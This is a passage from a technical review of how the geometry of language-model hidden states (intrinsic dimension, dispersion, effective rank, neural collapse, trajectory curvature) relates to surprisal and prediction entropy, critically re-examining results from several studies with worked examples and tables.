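The large first coordinate raises the cosines of the shuffled tokens, as rogue dimensions do in GPT-2, while their remaining differences spread over two dimensions instead of one. Changing the shared 10 to 1 lowers the average cosine of the shuffled tokens to −0.19 but doesn't change the distances between them or the dimension.

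The measurements in Llama are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Subtracting a mean vector before computing the cosines would show how much of the increase comes from a shared direction.

### Dimension and surprisal

For each layer, Viswanathan and colleagues computed the correlation between the logarithm of a prompt's dimension and its average surprisal, over all 2,244 unshuffled prompts. The correlation was positive in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B from the early layers onwards. In OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 using the first two neighbours and 0.73 using a wider neighbourhood. In the first version of the paper, which used the first two neighbours, they found no clear correlation in Pythia's last layer.

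Prompts that a model predicts poorly therefore tend to have token clouds of higher dimension. This correlation is better evidence than the shuffling experiment because it compares ordinary texts with one another. But each prompt contributes only one average over about a thousand predictions, so the correlation can't show whether the model is confident about a particular next token.

Differences between kinds of text may also explain part of the correlation. In a long table or repetitive code, for example, many tokens have similar contexts, which could give them similar vectors. The next token is also often easy to guess. Such a prompt could have both a low dimension and a low surprisal without either causing the other.

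The relationship also looks different over the training of a single model. In Pythia, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the dimension was low in all layers early in training, rose later, and fell slightly after step 64,000. Because the loss falls during training, a higher dimension went with better prediction while the dimension was rising. They suggest that two effects compete: a more capable model uses more dimensions, while better prediction reduces the number it needs.

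### From dimension to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation in three steps, which they checked in Llama's last layer:

1. The unembedding matrix turns hidden states into logits by a linear map, so the two clouds should have similar dimensions. The correlation between the logarithms of the two dimensions was 0.98.
2. Logits that fill more dimensions should give predictions with higher entropy. The correlation between the logarithm of the logits' dimension and the average next-token entropy was 0.6.
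3. Average entropy should be close to average surprisal over a long text, and in their data it was.

The first version reported 0.96 and 0.43 for the first two steps, using only the first two neighbours. Even at the later value of 0.6, dimension accounts for only 36% of the variation in entropy between prompts. The third step also requires the model's token probabilities to be about right on average, because entropy is the surprisal expected under those probabilities. The close match in Llama shows that they were about right for these texts.

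To support the second step, they worked out the expected entropy in two simplified cases. In the first version's example, D tokens have random logits between 0 and 1, and all other tokens have probability 0. Each of the D tokens is then at most e (about 2.7) times as probable as any other, so the distribution over them is nearly even and its entropy is close to ln(D).

The second case assumes that every way of dividing the probability among D tokens is equally likely. This gives an exact formula:

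expected entropy = 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/D

For large D, the sum is close to ln(D) − 0.42. It equals 1.93 for 10 tokens and 4.19 for 100. Doubling a large D adds about ln(2), or 0.69, to the expected entropy.

In both cases, D is the number of tokens that can come next. It is also essentially the dimension of the space of possible predictions, although in the second case the dimension is strictly D − 1 because the probabilities must sum to 1. The derivation therefore shows that entropy grows with the number of possible next tokens if the probabilities are spread among them in one of these two ways. A real prompt's logits may not be spread like this, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof.

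A general proof would need further assumptions, because prompts with the same dimension can have very different entropies. Suppose we add 10 to the logit of one token at every position in a prompt. The distances between positions stay the same, so the dimension does too. But if there are only three possible tokens, each with an original logit of 0, the entropy falls from 1.10 to about 0.001. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can also change the entropy considerably, but it leaves the dimension unchanged because the estimator uses only ratios of distances.

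The three steps concern the last layer, but the correlation with surprisal appears much earlier. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute this to a correlation above 0.6 between the dimensions of the inner layers and that of the last layer. That doesn't guarantee that the inner layers' dimensions also correlate with surprisal. If A and C each have a correlation of 0.6 with B, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

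The paper also examines predictions from the inner layers, using the tuned lens, which learns to convert each layer's hidden states into next-token probabilities. A higher dimension went with higher entropy in these predictions from the early layers onwards in GPT-2 models, and from the middle layers onwards in Pythia models. But in Llama the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20 and became positive only in the late layers. The paper doesn't explain this. The softmax argument is therefore a poor explanation for Llama's middle layers, where a higher dimension already goes with higher final surprisal but with lower entropy in the layer's own predictions.

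This leaves open whether dimension contains information that entropy doesn't. Viswanathan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from either the dimension or the tuned-lens entropy at each layer of Llama. For prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens in one jailbreak dataset, the classifiers were 92% accurate with dimension and 65% accurate with entropy. For shorter prompts from the same dataset, accuracy fell to between 59% and 68% with dimension but rose to between 88% and 98% with entropy. These results don't show which measure is more informative. Dimension estimates are less reliable for short prompts, but that doesn't explain why entropy did so much worse on the long ones.

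### Matrix-based entropy and effective rank

Other measures of spread use all pairs of tokens instead of nearest neighbours. Matrix-based entropy starts with a table of the dot products between every pair of token vectors in a text, called the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares p that add up to 1, and the entropy is

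S = minus the sum of p × ln(p)

The entropy is 0 if all the token vectors lie along one line through the origin and ln(k) if they are spread equally across k orthogonal directions. It measures how evenly the vectors are spread and isn't calculated from next-token probabilities, so a high value doesn't mean that the model is unsure.

This measure belongs to a family whose second-order version is −ln(sum of p²). If all token vectors have the same length, the sum of p² equals the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each token paired with itself. High cosines therefore mean low matrix-based entropy, whether they come from similar tokens or from a direction that all tokens share.

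Effective rank is a closely related measure. It usually uses singular values, which are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. We divide the singular values by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting shares, and take its exponential. This gives a smooth count of directions, which is 1 when there is a single direction and k when there are k directions of equal strength. The square roots give weaker directions more influence than they would have if we used the eigenvalues directly.

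The four-token example shows how far these measures can differ.

| Measure | Ordinary text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based entropy | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Effective rank | 1.86 | 2.22 |
| Matrix-based entropy after centring | 0 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank after centring | 1 | 2 |

Without centring, the shuffled tokens have less spread by matrix-based entropy but more by effective rank. After centring, both measures agree with intrinsic dimension. A claim that hard text has "more diverse" token vectors can therefore depend on which measure the researchers used and whether they subtracted the mean.

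In *Seq-VCR*, Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) used matrix-based entropy, without centring, to study why transformers struggle with arithmetic. When GPT-2 Small was given two five-digit numbers to multiply, the entropy of its token vectors dropped sharply in the middle layers, both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They call this "representation collapse" and suspect that it prevents the model from storing carried digits and other intermediate results.

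To counteract it, they added a penalty to the training loss. At each token position, the penalty discourages coordinates from barely varying across training examples or from varying together. They also tried inserting two "pause" tokens between the problem and the answer, which give the model extra positions for computation. The table shows how often GPT-2 Small got the whole answer right.

| Fine-tuning method | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
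|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Penalty | 52% | 0% |
| Penalty and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |

The penalty raised the entropy in the middle layers, but by itself it produced no correct answers to the five-digit problems. More varied vectors may have been necessary in this setting, but they weren't sufficient. The penalty could also have helped in some other way, because it acts on differences between training examples, while the entropy measures differences between the tokens of one example.

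In Arefin and colleagues' experiments, models with greater spread had lower loss, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues found higher loss on prompts with greater spread. The two results are compatible because Arefin and colleagues compared models trained in different ways on the same task, while Viswanathan and colleagues compared different texts in the same model. A training method that increases the spread on every text could improve predictions even if the hardest texts still had the most spread.

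## Spread across different contexts and perplexity

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the tokens inside each prompt. Li and colleagues instead took one vector from each of many texts, from the last position of the last layer. They defined the dispersion of N texts as the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs:

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × sum over all pairs i < j of (1 − cos(h_i, h_j))

Dispersion is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles.

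### Easy texts and hard texts

For each model, they drew 100,000 segments of 512 tokens, computed the model's perplexity on each, and sorted the segments by perplexity. They divided the sorted segments into bins of about 100 segments and picked bins at even intervals along the perplexity scale to include both very easy and very hard texts. They then computed the dispersion within each bin, so each value comes from texts with similar perplexity.

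Bins with lower perplexity had higher dispersion. The trend appeared in ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It also appeared in each of three collections: Wikipedia articles, news stories and biomedical papers.

The perplexity of a segment averages over hundreds of predictions, but the vector at the last position produces only one. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Llama 3.2 1B using only the perplexity of the last token, after contexts of 16 to 256 tokens, and found the same trend. Last-token perplexity is closer to a measure of confidence, but a text still falls into a high-perplexity bin when the model makes a confident wrong prediction.

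In Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity and dispersion had no clear correlation in the early layers, but the correlation grew stronger with depth. It was mostly absent before pretraining, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The trend describes differences between texts within one model. Dispersion is less reliable for comparing different models, as the GPT-2 family shows. The table gives the dispersion of 100 Wikipedia segments at two points in the last block.

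| Model | After attention | After the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.80 | 0.68 |

DistilGPT2 is the smallest of the four models, but its final vectors are more dispersed than those of GPT-2 Small and Medium. The vectors were always more dispersed after attention, but their dispersion correlated less with perplexity there. High dispersion at one point in a network therefore doesn't mean that dispersion there correlates strongly with perplexity.

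### Why confident predictions could spread apart

After the final normalisation, all hidden states have about the same length. A confident prediction requires large differences between logits, so a large part of the hidden state's length must lie along differences between unembedding vectors. An uncertain prediction requires small differences between logits, so the length must lie along directions that barely affect those differences. If the hidden states for uncertain predictions share these directions, the angles between them are small.

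Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), which are 120 degrees apart. The third coordinate of a hidden state then has no effect on the prediction. Each row of the table describes three contexts with hidden states of length 5.

| What the model predicts in three contexts | First hidden state | Top probability | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
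| a different token in each, with near certainty | (4, 0, 3) | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| a different token in each, less firmly | (1.4, 0, 4.8) | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| all tokens equally likely | (0, 0, 5) | 0.33 | 0 |
| the same token in all three, with near certainty | (4, 0, 3) | 0.995 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the other hidden states are copies of the first, rotated by 120 and 240 degrees in the first two coordinates. The last row shows that confidence alone doesn't produce dispersion, because the contexts must also lead to different tokens. In a real model, the probability can also be spread over different sets of tokens in different contexts, and then the hidden states don't have to be close together.

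### Neural collapse

Image classifiers develop a similar geometry when training continues long after they classify every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The final-layer vectors of all images in a class converge to the class's mean. Once centred, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible, which for three classes is 120 degrees. Each class's output vector also comes to point along its class mean. If language models did the same, the vectors of contexts with a confident prediction would line up with the output vector of their next token and so separate from those of other contexts.

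Language models don't meet the conditions under which neural collapse normally occurs. They have far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops early. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, tested how much of the pattern still appears. They trained 230 small models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on a set of synthetic children's stories and treated each of its 29,233 distinct tokens as a class. A context belonged to the class of the token that followed it. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma, so even identical contexts can belong to different classes.

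In larger and longer-trained models, the representations of contexts in the same class varied less relative to the distances between class means, and the class means were spread more evenly over the sphere. Both changes went with lower loss on held-out stories. Wu and Papyan subtracted the overall mean before measuring angles between class means, so a direction common to all contexts can't explain the result. The result therefore supports a link between spread and prediction, although it comes from comparing small models with one another, not easy texts with hard ones.

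The class means did not align with their tokens' output vectors, which is evidence against the idea that confident contexts separate by turning towards those vectors. Two things weaken this evidence. Wu and Papyan centred the class means but not the output vectors, and adding the same vector to every output vector changes their cosines with the class means without changing any prediction. A class also includes contexts in which the model gave the token a low probability, so its mean isn't the mean of the confident contexts alone.

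Model size doesn't account for all of these correlations. Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The evenness of the class means explained 49% of the variance in validation loss between the copies, and alignment with the output vectors explained 32%. Relative variation within classes explained 19%, which was barely significant.

### Contexts with the same continuation

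Li and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict neural collapse, under which contexts with the same next token should draw together. They searched Wikipedia text for sequences of ten tokens that occurred at least 100 times, and collected the 100 tokens before each of 100 occurrences. This gave 500 groups of contexts, and the contexts in each group shared a continuation and a subject. They then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.2 1B on Wikipedia text. As the training loss fell, the centres of the groups moved apart, but the contexts within each group also moved further from their centre.

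Part of the conflict comes from how the two studies measure spread. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means. If the variance and the distance both double, this measure falls to one eighth of its value, so a group can widen in absolute terms and still "collapse" by this measure.

A shrinking common component could also increase both distances in the Llama experiment. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one shared by all contexts, one shared by its group, and one unique to that state.

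| Squared lengths of the three parts | Cosine distance within a group | Cosine distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Both distances grow fivefold, although the parts that distinguish the groups and their members stay the same. If we subtracted the common part first, neither distance would change. Li and colleagues used raw cosines, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the groups really loosened or only the common part changed.

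### From bins of texts to one prediction

Dispersion describes a set of vectors, so a single hidden state has none. We could give each text a score, such as its average distance from a reference sample, but we couldn't judge from the trend across bins how well the score predicts a single text's perplexity, because averaging removes most of the variation between texts. If the score had a correlation of 0.2 with log perplexity across individual texts, the averages of the two over bins of 100 texts could have a correlation of about 0.9.

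The trend may also reflect differences between easy and hard texts other than the model's confidence. For example, the easy segments of Wikipedia might include many kinds of formulaic writing, such as sports tables and lists of species, each with its own direction. The hard segments might more often end where almost any word can follow. Li and colleagues found the trend within each collection, so it can't be explained by differences between collections, such as news and biomedicine, but it could be explained by differences within one. A stricter test would compare only segments that end in the same token, or that lead to an equally varied set of next tokens.

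A further difficulty is that dispersion depends on a single property of the bin. If we scale every hidden state in it to length 1 and call the mean of the results m, then

D = N / (N − 1) × (1 − |m|²)

Their finding is therefore equivalent to m being longer for hard texts than for easy ones. This could happen because hard texts resemble one another, or because all texts share a common direction that makes up more of the hidden state when the text is hard. Subtracting the mean of a broad sample before computing the cosines would help separate these explanations.

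Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with another measure, the Vendi score, and found the same trend in three Llama models. This score is the exponential of an entropy similar to the matrix-based entropy in the previous section. If it is computed from raw cosine similarities, a common direction affects it too, so the agreement between the two measures doesn't show whether a common direction explains the trend.

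Common directions can also change during training in ways that have little to do with prediction. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* examined seven Pythia models. In the late layers of those with at most 1,024 dimensions, the geometry became less organised for prediction during training, even though the loss improved. A few dominant directions had moved away from the directions the unembedding matrix uses, and removing the dominant ones revealed the predictive structure again. So raw cosines in a small model's late layers may mostly reflect directions that have little effect on the output.

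Spread also does not grow steadily as a model learns. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank in OLMo and Pythia models and found that it both rose and fell over three phases of pretraining.

### Right and wrong answers

Li and colleagues next asked whether dispersion could indicate how many questions a model answers correctly. They sorted questions from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, by whether a Llama model had answered them correctly. They then drew sets of 100 questions, ranging from 0% to 100% correct answers in steps of 10%, and measured the dispersion of the questions' final vectors. The table compares the 0% and 100% sets for the instruction-tuned models.

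| Exam and model | Dispersion, all wrong | Dispersion, all right | Perplexity of the questions, all wrong | Perplexity of the questions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 0.043 | 0.058 | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| MMLU, 3B | 0.092 | 0.153 | 4.75 | 4.74 |
| MMLU, 8B | 0.080 | 0.140 | 4.42 | 4.53 |
| ARC-Challenge, 1B | 0.040 | 0.061 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 0.090 | 0.144 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
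| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.079 | 0.118 | 15.8 | 16.3 |

Dispersion rose with accuracy in every case, while the perplexity of the questions hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that dispersion contains information beyond next-token confidence. But the perplexity of a question measures how predictable its wording is. A fair test would compare dispersion with the model's probability for its chosen answer, or with the entropy over the answer letters. A model that is sure of its answers picks different letters for different questions, which could spread the final vectors, while an unsure model gives all four letters similar probabilities every time. If so, dispersion would repeat what the output probabilities already show.

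The intermediate sets add little evidence, because their dispersion follows from three averages. If a share f of the questions has right answers, the dispersion is approximately

D(f) = f² × D(right, right) + 2f(1 − f) × D(right, wrong) + (1 − f)² × D(wrong, wrong)

For the 8B model on MMLU, the average distance is 0.140 between two correctly answered questions and 0.080 between two wrongly answered ones. The value for the half-and-half set implies an average of 0.127 between a correctly answered question and a wrongly answered one. The formula then predicts 0.098 for a set with 20% right answers, the same value Li and colleagues measured. On average, a correctly answered question is therefore further from the other questions than a wrongly answered one is. Whether this distance can flag a single error would depend on how much the distances of individual right and wrong questions overlap.

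The pattern also held on three other tests, but dispersion levels varied so much that no fixed threshold could separate reliable from unreliable answers across tests. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, sets with no correct responses had a dispersion of about 0.7, several times the value for entirely correct sets on MMLU. On HellaSwag, entirely correct sets stayed below 0.08.

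Within one test, dispersion can be used to estimate accuracy if some of its questions are labelled. Li and colleagues fitted a curve on 20% of MMLU, used another 10% to choose the type of curve, and estimated accuracy on the remaining 70% with an average error of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the estimate covers the remaining questions as a single batch, assuming the same accuracy as on the labelled 20% would have an expected error of less than one point. The curve could be more useful for a new batch that is harder or easier than the labelled questions, provided dispersion and accuracy were still related in the same way.

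### Ranking models by their output vectors

Li and colleagues also measured distances between unembedding vectors, which requires no text. For mathematics, they defined the "dispersion gap" as the average distance among the ten digits plus the average distance between digits and everyday words. They report that ranking nine Qwen checkpoints by this gap perfectly matched their ranking by accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Spearman (rank) correlations above 0.95, but their appendix lists eight checkpoints. The table gives the gaps calculated from the distances in that appendix.

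| Model | Gap, Euclidean distance | Gap, cosine distance | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.13 | 1.26 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.59 | 1.41 | 49.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.64 | 1.43 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.43 | 1.18 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.09 | 1.32 | 55.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.15 | 1.34 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.15 | 1.22 | 55.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.21 | 1.25 | 93.9% |

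Within each size, ranking the models by either gap gives the correct order of accuracy, which would happen by chance about once in 72 tries. The ranking fails across sizes, where Distill-Qwen-1.5B has the largest gap but is less accurate than the two larger distilled models. Over all eight checkpoints, the rank correlation is about 0.43 with Euclidean distances and 0.14 with cosine distances, so these figures don't support the claim of a perfect ranking.

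The order within each size is consistent with Nielsen's theorem, which shows that a model with the same predictions could have different cosines, but not that training produces such a model. Related checkpoints can share much of their training history, and further training on mathematics could both move the digits' vectors apart and improve accuracy. The distances would then be a result of the training rather than a cause of the better answers.

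Results for code depend on how distance is measured. CodeLlama-7B solves 33.5% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test, and Llama 2 7B solves 12.2%. CodeLlama-7B has a larger Euclidean gap for programming keywords (4.70 against 2.94) but a slightly smaller cosine gap (1.91 against 1.93). The Euclidean increase therefore comes from longer vectors rather than wider angles. In the 13B models, both gaps are larger for CodeLlama.

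Li and colleagues also followed one model, Olmo-7B, through 30 checkpoints. The gap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.95 with accuracy on HumanEval. Accuracy generally improves over training, so anything else that grows steadily, such as the number of training steps, would correlate with it about as strongly.

### Training a model to spread its vectors

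If dispersion helps prediction, increasing it during training should lower perplexity. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on Wikipedia text with a "push-away" term in the loss, which rewards a higher average cosine distance between the final vectors of all tokens in a batch. In a separate experiment, they reversed the term to pull the vectors closer together. The table gives the test perplexity after 1,000 steps.

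| Learning rate | Ordinary loss | Push-away | Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

The push-away term lowered perplexity by 1 to 3 points, with the smallest gain at the best learning rate. Changing the learning rate changed perplexity by 28 points. The models were also far from fully trained, since perplexity at the best rate had halved between steps 500 and 1,000. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the term from 11 values for each learning rate, so the push-away models were tuned more than the ordinary ones.

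Gains were larger when training used a mixture of Wikipedia and Python code and pushed apart only pairs from different sources. After 1,000 steps, perplexity fell by 12 to 26 points on Wikipedia, from a baseline between 167 and 176, and by 1.5 to 2 points on code, from a baseline between 22 and 24.

Pulling representations together hurt the model much more than pushing them apart helped, but this doesn't show that more spread than usual is helpful. A model needs representations that point in different directions to make different predictions, so a strong enough pull towards a single direction is bound to hurt it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether spread causes better prediction.

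By the formula for D, the push-away term penalises only the length of m, the mean of the normalised vectors, so it doesn't force the vectors to spread evenly either. Two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin would keep this penalty low, and so would removing a component that all tokens share. The term's gains may therefore come from shrinking that shared component, with little change in how the model separates one context from another.

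In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on the tokens of a single text. Their loss term covers the vectors in every layer and gives more weight to pairs separated by small angles. They trained four existing models further on 200 million tokens and measured average accuracy on ten language tests.

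| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | Dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34.4% | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.8% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1% | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.7% |

The gains over ordinary training were 0.7 to 1.5 points and held on average over three random seeds. In GPT-2 Small, however, a method that periodically resets the input embeddings did about as well, although it wasn't designed to change angles. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch with the dispersion loss, average accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.0%. Scores rose on six tests and fell on four, and a 7.4-point gain on TruthfulQA accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

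A comparison of model sizes motivated this loss. In small models such as GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the cosines between a text's tokens rose with depth, while in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B they stayed moderate or eventually fell. Four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward networks showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues summarise each model by the rank correlation between layer number and average cosine. This measures how consistently the cosine rises, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 can score as high as one from 0.10 to 0.99.

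A model can make better predictions without having wider angles between its token representations. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with distilled versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the cosines changed across the layers in much the same way in both. In Olmo-3 7B, cosines rose most consistently with depth before training, and later in training they fell with depth. This agrees with the LessWrong experiments, in which random weights produced tighter clusters than trained ones.

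### Comparing the signs

The results so far seem to disagree about whether spread goes with good or bad prediction. The table sorts them by the vectors compared.

| Vectors compared | Measure | Value when prediction is better | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last vectors of different texts | dispersion | higher | Li and colleagues: bins of texts |
| Last vectors of different prompts | intrinsic dimension | higher | Cheng and colleagues: shuffled against ordinary prompts |
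| All tokens of one prompt | average cosine | lower | Viswanathan and colleagues: shuffled against ordinary prompts |
| All tokens of one prompt | intrinsic dimension | lower | Viswanathan and colleagues: correlation with surprisal |
| Tokens of a short answer | average cosine | higher | Muttenthaler and colleagues: right against wrong answers |
| All tokens of one prompt | number of clusters | lower | Geshkovski and colleagues: an interpretation of their theory |

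As perplexity rises, dispersion across texts tends to fall and intrinsic dimension within a prompt tends to rise. Both can happen at once, as a simple example shows. Suppose the token vectors of each easy text lie along a line, and the lines for different texts point in different directions. Each text then has a dimension of 1, but the texts' last token vectors are widely dispersed. If the token vectors of each hard text fill many dimensions around a direction that all hard texts share, each text has a higher dimension and the last token vectors are less dispersed.

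Hidden states have higher cosine similarity when the model predicts worse, both across texts and within prompts. Both results may have the same cause: when the context provides little information, a direction common to all hidden states may make up more of each vector, which would raise cosines between texts and between tokens. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because both come from raw cosines.

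The finding on short answers has the opposite sign from the finding on whole prompts, but the short-answer model was fine-tuned to mark answers in a passage rather than to predict the next token.

The cosines in shuffled prompts conflict more directly with Geshkovski and colleagues' interpretation, because both concern how closely the tokens within one prompt align. But shuffled text is unusual, and a high average cosine doesn't necessarily mean there are few clusters. Counting clusters in ordinary prompts after centring and comparing the count with next-token entropy would test the interpretation directly.

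The conflict over contexts with the same next token is also partly unresolved. Measuring centred distances within and between the same 500 groups in Llama 3.2 1B would resolve it. The conflict would disappear if the groups had become tighter relative to the distances between them. If they had loosened even by that measure, neural collapse would be a poor description of how the model separates contexts.

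## Turning angles from one token to the next and the entropy of the prediction

Curvature, the angle by which the path of representations turns from token to token, can be calculated from only a few consecutive tokens, so researchers can compare it with the entropy of a single prediction. Dispersion requires vectors from many texts, and a reliable estimate of intrinsic dimension requires hundreds of tokens.

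If x_k is a layer's hidden state at token k, the step to the next token is

v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k

and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

c_k = arccos( v_k · v_(k+1) / (|v_k| |v_(k+1)|) )

An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it doubles back. A vector that all the states share doesn't affect curvature, but rogue dimensions can distort it because their values vary between tokens.

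### The angle to expect by chance

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, but successive steps are related because they share a point. The first step is x_2 − x_1 and the second is x_3 − x_2. Suppose the three states are independent, with a mean of zero and an average squared length of L². When we multiply out the dot product, every term averages to zero except −x_2 · x_2, which averages −L². Each step has an average squared length of 2L², so the expected cosine is about −1/2, or an angle of 120 degrees. If x_2 lies far out in some direction, the first step goes that way and the second usually comes back.

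In real models, each token's state keeps part of the previous token's state. Suppose each state is ρ times the previous one plus a new random vector, with the average length of the states held constant. The expected cosine between one change in state and the next is then −(1 − ρ)/2.

| Share carried over, ρ | Expected cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 120° |
| 0.3 | −0.35 | 110° |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 104° |
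| 0.9 | −0.05 | 93° |

The path gets straighter as ρ rises, even though it has no momentum. The best prediction of the next state is ρ times the current one, regardless of the path's previous direction.

### Straighter paths in the middle layers

The idea that a predictive system might straighten its internal paths comes from research on vision. The pixel values of a video change in ways that are hard to extrapolate. Hénaff and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the visual system transforms them so that successive states lie closer to a straight line, and their experiments on human perception supported this. AlexNet, an image classifier that isn't trained to predict anything over time, didn't straighten its inputs.

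Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, applied the same measure to language models. They ran 8,408 sentences through GPT-2 XL and averaged the angles within each sentence. The average fell by roughly 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle layers, then rose again for many sentences. An untrained copy of the model showed no such fall. The angle fell more in larger GPT-2 models and in models trained on more text, though the reduction levelled off beyond 100 million words.

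More predictable sentences also had straighter paths. The correlation between a sentence's curvature and its surprisal was highest around layer 20 of 48. This surprisal came from counts of three-word sequences, so it measures how common the wording is and not GPT-2's own confidence. Hosseini and Fedorenko also gave the model the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and had it add seven more, choosing the most probable token each time. The model's continuations had straighter paths than the human ones. Hosseini and Fedorenko take this as a sign that the model favours straight paths, but text made of top-ranked tokens is also unusually predictable, which could explain the result.

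Their proposed explanation is that a straight path lets the model predict its next state by linear extrapolation. Taken literally, this doesn't fit the size of the angles. In their plots for GPT-2 XL, the sentence averages lie between roughly 100 and 130 degrees, so even the straighter paths turn by more than a right angle on average. If all steps have the same length, repeating the last step predicts the next state better than assuming no change only when the angle is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, repeating the last step gives an error of 1.6 step lengths, compared with one for assuming no change. The model could still extrapolate within a few directions, even if the angle between whole vectors is large.

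Hosseini and Fedorenko themselves offer an alternative explanation, that prediction may favour contextual information that changes slowly, which would straighten the path as a by-product. The table above shows that slow change could be enough to explain the straightening, since a ρ of 0.3 already lowers the angle from 120 to 110 degrees. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) is also evidence against extrapolation. It found that the direction of one step hardly persists into the next at the layer used for prediction, and concluded that the model doesn't use the path's direction in its own processing.

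### Where straightening and good prediction separate

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, looked for straightening in Gemma-2-27B as it learned a new pattern from its prompt. In one task, they placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model the words along a random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the last. As the context included more of the walk, the model gave higher logits to valid next words, and its representations followed a straighter path through short test walks. Across five context lengths, the average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the average logit of the valid words. Because both averages rise with context length, a strong correlation across five points is expected and shows little about individual predictions.

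The test walks also filled fewer dimensions when the context was longer. This agrees with Viswanathan and colleagues' finding that a prompt's token cloud has a lower dimension when the model predicts the prompt well.

The link disappeared in question-and-answer prompts. When the model saw several countries with their capitals and then had to name another capital, each example further straightened the path over the fixed formatting between question and answer. The path didn't straighten over the answer itself, even though Hosseini and colleagues had kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. On riddles, the path over the answer was less straight after eight examples than after one. Straightness therefore seems to indicate that a text continues a familiar sequence, which is only one reason a model can be confident.

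Sentence boundaries are another exception. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that the path of a language model's hidden states straightens briefly at the last word of a sentence, while surprisal peaks just afterwards. The model predicts how the next sentence begins from roughly the state at that last word, so the straighter path here comes just before a word that the model predicts badly.

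### Curvature and next-token entropy

Unlike these experiments, *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) compared curvature with the entropy of individual predictions. It tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on narrative passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which each passage's final word is predictable only from the whole passage, and on 5,815 sentences of 10 to 30 tokens.

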